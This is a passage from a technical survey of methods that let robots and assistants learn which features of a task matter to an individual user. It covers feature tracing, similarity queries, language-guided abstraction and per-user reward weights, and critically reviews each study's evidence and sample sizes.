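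In the experiments, an average trace had 39 states. Every earlier state should score higher than every later one, so such a trace provides 741 ordered pairs. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. Ten average traces give 7,500 training pairs. A small neural network learns to score states between 0 and 1 by fitting these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards.

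When the robot returns to the original push, it changes the new feature's weight in proportion to how much the push altered the feature's total along the path, then plans a new path.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues first taught six features to a physical Jaco arm themselves. These included distance from the table, keeping the cup upright, and keeping away from a person, with more room in front than at the side. They tested each learned feature on 10,000 arm positions, many far from the traces. Most features closely resembled the intended ones. The hardest, which penalizes passing between two objects, had roughly the right shape but lacked the detail.

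These results provide only limited evidence about learning from raw data. The robot's input contained both positions and orientations, and the network picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers avoided this by giving the network only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature, so they had already partly decided what matters.

### Comparison with learning from demonstrations

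The obvious alternative is deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the whole task and a neural network learns a reward from the raw data. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared the two on three tasks. In each, the robot knew two features and lacked a third:

| Task | Known and relevant | Known but irrelevant | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance from the table | Cup upright | Distance from the laptop |
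| 2 | Distance from the laptop | Cup upright | Distance from the table |
| 3 | Distance from the table | Cup upright | Distance from the person |

The true reward gave the two relevant features a weight of 10 each and the upright cup a weight of 0, to test whether the methods could learn to ignore a feature. The rival network also received the known features. It learned from up to ten demonstrations, which the researchers chose to be as informative as possible. The demonstrations averaged 61 states each, compared with 39 for a trace.

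FERL came closer to the true reward on all three tasks with any amount of data. Its error shrank as the number of traces grew, while the network's error did not and depended heavily on which demonstrations the network was trained on. Paths planned with FERL's rewards for 100 random pairs of start and goal also scored better under the true reward.

Part of this advantage comes from the person giving traces knowing which one feature was missing, whereas the network had to learn both what mattered and how much from demonstrations. The comparison therefore supports asking people about features when they can identify what is missing, but provides little evidence about cases where they can't.

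### Twelve people teach features

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues then asked 12 people from their campus to teach features. Because of the COVID pandemic, participants moved a simulated arm with a cursor instead of handling a real one. After practising on one feature, each person gave ten traces for each of the three missing features in the table.

The participants' features were far more accurate than random ones. They were somewhat less accurate than the researchers' own, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). When combined with an expert's corrections, the participants' features gave better rewards than those the deep network had learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot.

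No participant in the study went through the whole procedure. The researchers told participants which feature to teach and supplied the corrections themselves, so no participant had to notice that the robot was missing something. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test features people know only implicitly, and that someone who wants the robot to be "comfortable" may not know how to trace that feature.

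In the survey, participants who taught all three features better than average were also more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. People may therefore have some sense of when their teaching has gone wrong, but with only 12 participants, this is weak evidence.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of this work by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), the robot starts with no features and people teach it each one in turn. This approach still usually beat learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation. Errors in several taught features probably add up.

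### Features that people forget to demonstrate

A robot can also have the right feature and still learn the wrong weight, because people cannot attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup level and let the arm drift past the laptop at varying distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own $\beta$:

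$$P(\tau)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects behaviour. A person who cares a lot about the laptop ($w$ = 5) but pays little attention to it ($\beta$ = 0.2) behaves exactly like one who cares little ($w$ = 1) and pays full attention ($\beta$ = 1). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these two people, so a robot that assumes full attention will wrongly conclude that the first cares little about the laptop.

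The proposed solution is for the robot to ask about features that people don't seem to have attended to. Features that people attend to vary little from one demonstration to the next, so the robot looks for features that vary a lot. It judges this by comparing the demonstrations with simulations in which a demonstrator does or does not care about the feature. It then names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests new demonstrations. When it learns the weights, it treats the new demonstrations as informative about that feature and the old ones as mostly uninformative.

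Merker and colleagues ran an experiment with 12 people and a real Franka arm. Each participant gave new demonstrations after no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. Naming the feature raised the reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016, so watching the robot's mistakes was no more useful than no guidance.

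These are small changes under favourable conditions. The researchers had told participants about all four goals of the task, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the effect of the robot's question but not its ability to detect which feature to name. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when they compare paths. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the user names features for the robot instead.

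### Asking which paths are similar

FERL requires people to break down what they care about into separate features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses *similarity queries*, in which a person watches three paths and picks the two that are most alike. The person may pick two paths that look quite different because both stay low over the table and far from the laptop. These choices show which differences matter to the person, without the person having to describe them.

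The system trains a neural network $\phi$ that turns each path into a short vector. For a chosen pair $a$ and $p$ and an odd one out $n$, it minimizes the *triplet loss*

$$\max\big(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\alpha,\ 0\big),\qquad d(x,y)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert^2$$

and does the same with $a$ and $p$ swapped. Suppose the margin $\alpha$ is 1, the chosen paths are at a squared distance of 4, and the odd one out is at 3 from $a$. The loss is then 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and training pulls the pair together and pushes the third path away. The loss reaches zero once the odd one out is farther away than the partner by at least 1.

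After this stage, the system freezes the representation and trains a separate reward on top of it for each user, using ordinary comparisons of two paths.

### SIRL in simulation

Bobu, Liu and colleagues began with simulated people in two environments. GridRobot is a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, and each path is represented by 19 numbers. JacoRobot simulates an arm with seven joints, and each path is represented by 2,037 numbers. In both environments, the simulated people cared about four features.

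The researchers knew the true features, so they could measure alignment directly. They fitted the best linear map from the learned representation to the four features and recorded the remaining error, which is the error term in the previous section's alignment formula. They also trained 20 different rewards on each representation and tested how well these predicted new choices. The baselines were a representation trained to reconstruct its input without human help, several pretrained on people's preferences, and one with random, untrained weights.

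With 1,000 queries, SIRL did best on both measures in both environments. With 100 queries in JacoRobot, the version of SIRL trained from scratch performed at a random level, and the version that started from the reconstruction network did no better than that network alone.

The random representation often beat those pretrained on preferences. In GridRobot, spreading the same number of comparisons over 50 simulated people gave a worse representation than no training. Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that merely correlate with the answers in the data. A user's reward is then learned from a representation that has already discarded or mixed up what matters, whereas random weights are not biased towards any feature. A shared representation learned from other people's preferences can therefore make personalization worse for a new user.

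### SIRL with ten people

Ten people, most with a technical background, then each answered 100 similarity queries about a simpler version of JacoRobot with only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers combined all 1,000 answers into one representation. Each participant also received a scenario and compared 100 pairs of paths with it in mind. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen made it sensible to keep the robot high above the table.

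The resulting representation predicted the two features about twice as well as a random one. Rewards built on it also predicted participants' choices better than rewards built on the random one, but the gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants said paths looked more or less similar depending on the camera angle. Others struggled when two paths matched on one feature but differed on the other, so their answers may have depended partly on which feature they cared about more.

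To test how well the representation worked for new users, Bobu, Liu and colleagues left out one participant at a time, trained it on the other nine, and fitted a reward for the person left out. The results were almost indistinguishable from those for people who had helped train the representation.

Everyone in this experiment had the same representation, and only the rewards differed. The success with held-out users is evidence that people can share a human-aligned representation, but not that fitting the representation to each person would help. If anything, it suggests that a person's own similarity answers added little once nine other people had answered. But the researchers had explained the two relevant features to everybody beforehand, and they acknowledge that they almost "engineered" participants' representations. Without that explanation, the ten people might have agreed less.

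Testing whether a representation is personal would require a different experiment, in which the system learns a representation from one person's similarity answers and the test is whether it predicts that person's choices better than a representation learned from someone else. This would have been hard with 100 answers per person, because SIRL failed with that many in the simulation with four features.

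Such an experiment could be worthwhile, because similarity answers may show how a person scales the features, which choices cannot. Suppose path Q differs from path P by 2 in length, and path R differs from P by 1 on the laptop feature. Someone who weighs the features equally will say that P is more like R than Q. If Ana weighs the laptop feature five times as heavily, the distance from P to R grows from 1 to 5, and she will say that P is more like Q. SIRL averages over these differences because it combines everybody's answers.

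### What ten or twelve participants can establish

Studies of this size can show that a method works for people other than its inventors, and they can detect large effects, such as the gap between taught and random features. They are much less useful for estimating how often a method fails. Even if all 12 participants in a study succeeded, the true failure rate among similar people could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, or 26% if the study had only 10 participants.

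A small sample also can't show that two groups perform equally. The FERL study found no significant difference between novices and experts, but it might well have found one with 50 participants. The ten results in SIRL's held-out test are also not independent, because any two of the ten representations share most of their training data.

Recruiting more participants of the same kind wouldn't make the samples more representative. Technically trained people in their twenties are probably used to thinking about distances, angles and axes, as a feature trace requires. The SIRL and FERL papers both caution that their results apply to this population. Robots that carry cups or fetch things would be especially useful to older and disabled people, but neither study tested people from these groups.

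### Learning from what users try out

Similarity queries are extra work, since the user answers them before the robot does anything useful. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) collect similar data while people customize a robot for themselves. Their method, CLEA, ran on Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped people find objects in a room. Twenty-five participants designed the robot's signals for states such as "searching" and "found it", choosing from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements.

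The interface showed up to 100 options at a time, and participants could try any of them on the robot. CLEA treats the options a person tried as similar to each other and different from those they ignored, and trains on these groups with the same triplet loss as SIRL. An exploratory action took 9 seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds for choosing a favourite from three options. Participants performed about 73 exploratory actions each.

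Dennler and colleagues tested the features on 42 new people, who each ranked sets of five behaviours. For videos and sounds, a version of CLEA predicted their rankings better than all the alternatives. For head movements, the random representation tied for first. With simple linear rewards, some version of CLEA came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the best of the three versions varied, so a designer would still have to find out which one suits a given robot.

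This is stronger evidence about new users than SIRL provides. The groups were larger, the second group had no part in training, and people expressed their own tastes instead of following a scenario. As in SIRL, however, everyone shares the same representation. Some of what participants tried had little to do with their own preferences but still helped predict other people's. Dennler and colleagues expect the method to work less well for people who already know their robot, because such people have less reason to explore.

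### Aligning what a robot sees

Most of these robots received positions and angles as numbers. A robot that works from camera images has many more ways to latch on to something irrelevant. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, define *visual representation alignment* through triplets of videos. For a representation $\phi$, let

$$S_\phi=\{(i,j,k): d(\phi(i),\phi(j))<d(\phi(i),\phi(k))\}$$

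be the set of all triplets in which video $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$. Aligning a robot with a person means making the robot's set as similar as possible to the person's. Nobody has to know what the representation in the person's head looks like, since answers about videos are enough to sample from the set.

A method called RAPL asks people to rank three videos by preference, and assumes that the best is more similar to the second best than to the worst. It uses the rankings only to adjust a pretrained vision network. The network then represents the frames of the robot's behaviour and those of a video the person likes, and the reward is higher the less one set of representations would have to change to match the other. In a simulated task where an arm had to push objects together, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time with 150 rankings, compared with at most about 10% for a standard reward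 model trained on the same rankings. RAPL still reached 45% with 25 rankings. However, all the rankings came from a simulated person.

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with real human rankings and a physical arm. The robot had to pick up a cup by its handle, lift a bag of chips without crushing it, and place a fork gently in a bowl. RAPL learned from 20 rankings per task, then generated 200 artificial ones to retrain the robot. The table gives the share of 15 trials that the user judged good.

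| Training | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard reward model, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard reward model, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 amounts to one or two trials, so RAPL's lead over 100 handmade rankings on two tasks is weak evidence that it works better, as is its lead over 60 rankings on the cup and fork tasks. The comparison at 20 rankings is more convincing because RAPL is ahead by 0.3 to 0.5 on every task. Needing fewer rankings matters in practice, since collecting 200 for one task took about a day.

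In principle, RAPL can fit a representation to a single user. The experiment didn't test whether it had done so, because nearly everyone shares the preference it used, which was to keep the chips intact.

Preferences can also change with the situation. Ana may want a full mug kept away from her laptop but not mind an empty one. According to *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), earlier methods for learning reward representations left out such context. The paper's method learns features whose importance changes gradually with context.

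### One encoder and a few rewards

Even with a very good shared representation, each user still has to teach the robot a reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, share this teaching across groups of similar users. They also group users because the United States requires software validation and clinical evaluation for medical powered exoskeletons, which a manufacturer can hardly do separately for every wearer.

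The PREC method first trains a shared encoder on all users' movement data to predict how the robot's state will change next. This stage uses no human judgements. PREC then freezes the encoder and learns a small number of rewards from clips that users have labelled good or bad. It assigns each user to the reward that best explains their labels, retrains each reward mainly on the labels of its assigned users, and repeats. Each user's labels also count a little towards the other rewards, which prevents a reward with few assigned users from being fitted to only a handful of labels.

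Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who labelled 50 or 100 clips each. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied users better on average than a single shared reward, a separate reward for each user, or a version of Poddar and colleagues' inferred user vectors. It also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The separate rewards apparently fitted too much noise because each user gave so few labels.

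The shared encoder added between 0.01 and 0.12 to average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1. In SIRL's arm simulation, by contrast, a representation learned without human judgements did badly. This may be because PREC's scripted users cared about properties of the movement itself, such as posture, speed and regularity. An encoder needs those properties to predict movement, but not the arm's distance from a laptop.

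All 30 scripted users also weighed the same three properties, so none had a concern that the others lacked. Someone like Ana could join the nearest group and still have a robot that carries coffee over her laptop if nobody else in it shared her concern. Kim and colleagues plan to extend the method to real people's preferences and physical robots.

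## Experiments in which language sets a robot's abstraction

Ana could have told the robot about her laptop in one sentence, with much less work than tracing a feature or answering 100 similarity queries. But "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" does not specify which of the robot's measurements to use, whether her phone counts too, or what else she would mind. Since 2024, researchers, many of them at MIT, have used language models to fill in what users leave out. The models mostly draw on what people usually want, so these experiments also test how well a typical user's preferences can substitute for a particular user's.

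### Masking what a task does not need

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced *language-guided abstraction* (LGA). A captioning program turns the robot's camera image into a list of objects and colours. Given the user's instruction, a language model classifies each object type and colour as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The system then builds a mask of the image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0.

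The robot learns by imitating demonstrations, but it sees only the masks. If the instruction is "bring me a fruit", oranges and apples both appear as marked areas, so demonstrations with oranges also teach the robot about apples. The mask must keep everything the task requires, but if it keeps too much, the robot needs more demonstrations.

In experiments with a simulated arm and GPT-4, the masks resembled ones that people specified by hand, worked about as well, and took much less time to produce. Three of the researchers decided which objects counted as, for example, something that holds water, so the test did not involve individual tastes.

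LGA computes the abstraction $\hat f(s,\ell)$ from the scene $s$ and the instruction $\ell$. The formula doesn't include the user, so two people who give the same instruction in the same scene get the same mask. In one version, people can edit the list of relevant features, which allows for personal differences but requires them to read the list.

### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) add a third input. Their method, PLGA, computes $\hat f(s,\ell,\theta)$, where $\theta$ describes in words what the user cares about. The user has not stated $\theta$, so the system has to infer it from behaviour. Suppose someone tells a robot to throw away a can and demonstrates the task twice, steering it around a drill on the floor the first time and straight over a shirt the second time. PLGA then proceeds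 in five steps:

1. It looks for two demonstrations whose movements differ by more than a set distance although LGA gives both scenes the same abstraction. Here LGA ignores both the drill and the shirt, because the instruction mentions neither.
2. It tells the language model what the two scenes have in common and how they differ, and asks which preferences could explain the change in behaviour. The model attaches a probability to each.
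3. It calculates the entropy of these probabilities, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is high when no answer stands out.
4. If the entropy is below a threshold, PLGA adopts the most probable preference. Otherwise it asks the user.
5. It asks the language model again which objects matter, this time with the preference in the prompt, and trains the robot on the new masks.

The experiments used an entropy threshold of 1.0. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.64, so the robot would act on its guess. It would ask if four preferences were equally likely, because their entropy is about 1.39.

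The language model's prompt indicates that the person moved differently but not how, so walking up to the drill would produce the same prompt as walking around it. This does limited harm because the new mask shows the drill in either case, and the robot can learn from the demonstrations whether to approach the drill or avoid it.

A confident mistake is more serious, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not whether they are right. If the model assigns 0.8 to "avoids electronics" but the person is worried about sharp tools, entropy is low and the robot never asks the person.

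Peng, Bobu and colleagues tested PLGA, without asking users questions, in nine simulated scenarios, three for each of three tasks. A robot arm had to pick up an object, put one down or sweep food across a table. The hidden preferences included picking ripe tomatoes, putting things down on stable surfaces, and keeping clear of hot stoves. For each scenario, a program supplied 20 demonstrations, ten with the relevant feature and ten without. The test scenes also contained relevant objects that were not in the demonstrations.

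PLGA tended to succeed more often than LGA and a robot that imitated from unmasked images, but the gain was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. If there were no real difference, we would expect about 0.45 false positives from nine tests at the 5% level, so luck is unlikely to explain all four. The other five results are inconclusive, perhaps because the researchers tested each policy on only five sampled scenes.

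These results provide only limited evidence about personalization, because the researchers deliberately picked preferences that people generally hold, and the language model guessed them from general knowledge. Most people want to avoid hot stoves, for example, so a robot that learns this preference has learned little about its owner in particular.

### When the preference is personal

The user study came closer to testing individual tastes. Twelve people aged 18 to 29 stated preferences that a language model could hardly guess, such as a favourite food, a preferred dish, or a kind of object to avoid. The model's answers had higher entropy for these tasks than for the earlier ones, as the rule for asking requires. However, the researchers set the entropy threshold after seeing these values, so it might not suit other tasks.

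Participants stated their preferences in a sentence and, for comparison, edited LGA's list of relevant features. They found stating their preferences significantly less demanding, frustrating and effortful than editing the list, and rated the two methods' performance about the same.

The researchers then trained policies on the stated preferences and scored them against the feature lists that participants had edited by hand. Policies based on participants' own answers did best. Among the methods that did not ask participants, ordinary LGA did best, although it does not try to infer hidden preferences, so PLGA gained no advantage from guessing personal preferences. Because the researchers asked every participant, the study shows that asking helps, but not that the entropy rule would make a robot ask at the right moments.

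Peng, Bobu and colleagues also ran PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the demonstrations, a person steered it around a drill, but directly to the bin when only a shirt lay on the floor. In new scenes, Spot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, neither of which had appeared in training. Most failures came from the captioning program.

Spot avoided the laptop because the inferred preference was about electronics, which include both drills and laptops. A person who avoids drills because they are sharp could have given the same demonstrations. That person's robot would take needless detours around laptops and might walk over scissors.

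### Adding, generalizing and masking features

PLGA has no procedure for repeated corrections. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALGAE, an iterative method that adds features to the list $\phi$ used by a linear reward. The robot plans its best path under the current reward. A language model compares this path with the user's demonstration, names the missing feature that best explains the difference, and writes code to compute it. The robot appends the feature to $\phi$, refits all the weights, and repeats these steps until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

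Nobody has to name or trace the feature. A simulated arm learned in this way to keep coffee away from a laptop. When the researchers moved its destination, it scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best). However, the simulation determined when to stop by comparing paths using the true features, which a real robot would not have.

ALGAE can only add features. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also widen and remove them. The user watches the robot carry out its current plan and types a correction, and GPT-4o then edits the feature list with three operations:

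- ADD checks whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they do not, the model names one new feature and writes code for it.
- GENERALIZE summarizes the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences. It then checks each feature against this purpose and widens it if appropriate, for example from distance to the laptop to distance to anything electronic.
- MASK goes through the features one by one and deletes those that the robot does not need for its reward.

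FLEX runs the operations in this order so that GENERALIZE can widen a feature that ADD has just created, and MASK can evaluate every feature in its final form. In any other order, the system would have to repeat some steps to make the list consistent.

Language determines which features count, and the robot then learns their weights from demonstrations. FLEX therefore ignores the part of a correction that concerns a weight, such as "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". MASK is a partial exception, because it lets a user set a weight to zero with a sentence instead of more demonstrations.

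### Seven faulty feature lists

In the first experiment, a robot had to reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid while avoiding objects such as hot appliances. The robot started with a faulty list of features and received a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Depending on the scenario, the right response was to add distance to the stove as a feature, broaden that feature to cover all heat sources, remove distance to the fridge, or make several of these changes.

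The experiment compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. Mask-From-Exhaustive (MFE) lists every feature the language model can generate and deletes the irrelevant ones. The unscaffolded method (USF) prompts the model once for a complete new list. The table shows average rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
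| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so methods with only one of them predictably fall behind. The comparison with USF is more informative because USF's single prompt could in principle produce any edit. USF nearly matched FLEX when the robot had to add one feature and delete another, but scored only 0.64 on the simpler task of adding one. Breaking the edit into steps made GPT-4o more reliable. The steps might matter less with newer language models.

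The researchers also ran each operation separately 105 times. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, all three operations would be right for about 83% of corrections, and five corrections in a row would be error-free only 39% of the time. Users can correct the robot again, so the good results over longer sequences probably depend partly on later corrections fixing earlier mistakes.

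### Why feature lists that only grow get worse

The second experiment tested five corrections in a row on a simulated Franka arm, with objects changing between stages. In one sequence, the arm carries coffee for a user who wants to protect all electronic devices:

| Stage | What the user sees | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | ADD closeness to the bowl |
| 2 | A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | ADD distance from the laptop |
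| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | MASK the bowl feature |
| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | A phone but no laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | GENERALIZE from laptops to electronics |

The first correction is a mistake because the user does not care about the bowl. A method that only adds features never removes this mistake, so by stage 3 the bowl feature pulls the arm towards the laptop while the laptop feature pushes it away.

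Unnecessary features also make it harder to learn the right weights. Suppose the robot measures closeness to a laptop and closeness to a bowl, and Ana's true weights are −4 and 0. If the bowl stands next to the laptop in every demonstration, the two features have nearly the same values, and any two weights that add up to −4 explain her behaviour equally well. A fitting procedure that starts both weights at zero and adjusts them equally ends with both near −2. When somebody moves the bowl across the table, the robot avoids the laptop only half as strongly as it should and makes needless detours around the bowl. Without the bowl feature, the only laptop weight that fits the demonstrations is −4.

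Demonstrations with the bowl in different places would resolve the ambiguity, but the robot needs more of them as the list of features grows. Adding narrow features also doesn't prepare it for new objects. A robot with separate features for laptops and phones still has no feature that applies to a calculator.

Stage 4 shows how such a gap can go unnoticed. The robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is in the same place, so the user sees the right behaviour and has no reason to object. The error becomes visible when the laptop is gone.

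FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its high score on earlier and later stages. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated. The averages also include sequences in which the arm carried a lit candle past flammable objects or a bowling ball past fragile ones.

### Twelve people correct a robot towards a given goal

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then used FLEX, ALGAE and MFE for five corrections each. They watched the simulated arm's current path alongside a goal path and typed whatever they thought would make the current path match the goal. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on performing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour intact. The difference between FLEX and MFE was significant only for understanding their intent. Ratings for ease of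 use did not differ significantly.

The participants worded their own corrections, but the researchers fixed the goal of each task in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, to make the conditions comparable. The study therefore shows that FLEX can handle the way people phrase corrections. It provides little evidence about unusual preferences, because a language model given a description of a full coffee cup and a laptop can probably infer most of the goal on its own.

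The FLEX paper acknowledges that the method handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. One reason may be the GENERALIZE step, which widens features. If Ana wants to protect her laptop but doesn't care about the old office phone, widening "laptop" to "electronics" makes the robot protect both, which suits the average laptop owner but not her. FLEX has no operation for narrowing a feature. It would have to add a new laptop feature and then delete the electronics one, but GENERALIZE runs between those two steps and could widen the new feature too.

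### Letting demonstrations overrule a wrong mask

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give the language model less power over the result. A coffee-carrying robot describes each state $s$ with 19 numbers. The language model reads an instruction $\ell$ and sets $m_j$ to 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it is not. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would make every mistake in the mask final, so training instead adds a penalty:

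$$\sum_s\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise added to number $j$. Training penalizes the reward model whenever a supposedly irrelevant number changes its output, but the model can still use that number if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters.

This soft mask performed well even when the language model made mistakes. Hard masks from the same model performed poorly, especially with many demonstrations, presumably because the robot could not use what the demonstrations showed about the deleted numbers. A reward model that only received the instruction as input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the soft mask.

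For each of five features, a simulated user could want the robot close to it, want the robot far from it, or not care. Excluding the user who cares about nothing, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, including wanting coffee near the laptop. The mask does not specify whether the robot should be close or far, so the language model's prior about sensible behaviour cannot turn "close" into "far". But the instructions in this experiment named the features that mattered, and a user with an odd preference might not name them.

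When an instruction was incomplete, such as "Stay away", a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and generated possible meanings. The correct one was among them 76.4% of the time. Masks based on the clarified instructions still missed about 12% of the relevant numbers, while masks based on clear instructions missed none, so the mistakes mainly affect people who give incomplete instructions.

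A preference can also go directly into a robot's prompt, without an abstraction. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and text into movements. The benchmark contains 37 preferences, such as placing a mug with its handle outwards. The models had trouble following them without further training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations helped, but the models still generalized poorly and struggled to combine preferences. The benchmark covers only preferences that people can put into words and a program can check, so it leaves out some that may be even harder to follow.

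### How typical is the typical user?

A language model's general knowledge helps most when a person's behaviour shows which part of it applies. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) had a language model compare a user's demonstrations with paths the user did not prefer and summarize the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot met new objects, the model used that intent to match them to familiar ones. The robot then treated modelling clay like the paintbrush from training and ignored a toothbrush, despite its similar name.

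One baseline prompted the same language model to match the objects without giving it the intent. GIFT was more accurate than this baseline, and than others based on looks or names, at predicting which of two paths the user would prefer. It beat the next best method by 7% on two simple tasks and by 20% on two tasks where users could have different purposes. So demonstrations can steer a language model away from its default interpretation. However, the purposes were familiar categories, such as valuables or reading material. Amin and colleagues also warn that the model varies unpredictably in how broadly it states an intent, and that GIFT does not abstain when it is uncertain.

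*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often a default would fit. It studies calibrated features, whose importance depends on context. Twelve people taught a robot their preferences about carrying sharp utensils near a person and moving near a hot stove. For each feature, they compared 100 pairs of situations and chose the one in which the robot respected that feature better. They rated the resulting features as significantly closer to their preferences than the original feature, which ignored context. Ratings levelled off after about 50 comparisons.

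For the distance from a person, six of the 12 participants had roughly the same preference, and the other six described five different variations on it. For the distance from the stove, seven agreed and five had variants of their own. A robot that always assumed the most common preference would have been about right for half of the participants on distance from a person and slightly more on distance from the stove. With so few participants, the true share of people with the most common preference about distance from a person could be anywhere from 21% to 79%, and the researchers grouped the answers only after seeing them. Even so, the participants disagreed about ordinary safety, where one might expect a language model's assumptions to be most reliable.

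Forsey-Smerek and colleagues conclude that common preferences may be a useful starting point but that personalization is crucial. The starting point matters most when a robot knows little about its user. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, warns that sparse data can push a system towards stereotypical assumptions, and that errors can become entrenched when it builds its model of the user. Language models also carry this risk because, as Peng, Bobu and colleagues note, internet text does not represent the preferences of people around the world.

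A robot can also adjust how much it relies on the habits of typical users. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) describes a robot that looks for objects in a home using two rankings of the rooms, one based on where people in general keep things and the other on the resident's traits. A gate sets the weight of each ranking for each object and resident.

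## Benchmarks of reward models with weights for each user

Reward-based personalization relies on choices the user has made rather than on a language model's assumptions about the typical person, which are least useful for someone with unusual tastes. Researchers have tested it mostly on language assistants because large datasets of people's choices between replies already exist.

### When one reward suits nobody

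Training an ordinary reward model on people who disagree works something like a majority vote. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* for people who judge the same two responses. A single reward model that fits their answers predicts, for every person, the share of the group that chose each response. The larger the majority, the further this prediction is from the minority's choice.

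Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one reply and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's reply always disappoints the other 49%. A system that gives each reply in proportion to its support disappoints every user about half the time. A system that adapts its reply to the user could give everyone the reply they prefer.

Averaging weights can also favour an option that is nobody's first choice. Suppose the coffee robot can also take a path E that scores 0.7 on both speed and steadiness. Ben and Ana each give E a reward of 4.2, less than the 4.4 each gives their own favourite path. With their weights averaged, those two paths get 3.9 and E gets 4.2, so the robot takes E.

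### Shared rewards and personal weights

A factored reward model learns $K$ reward functions from many people's comparisons and gives each user one weight for each function. Three groups proposed this design at about the same time: Barreto and colleagues, who call the shared functions *reward features*; Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*; and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), who introduced PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Training adjusts the shared functions and the training users' weights together. For a new user, the system freezes the functions and fits only the weights by ordinary logistic regression.

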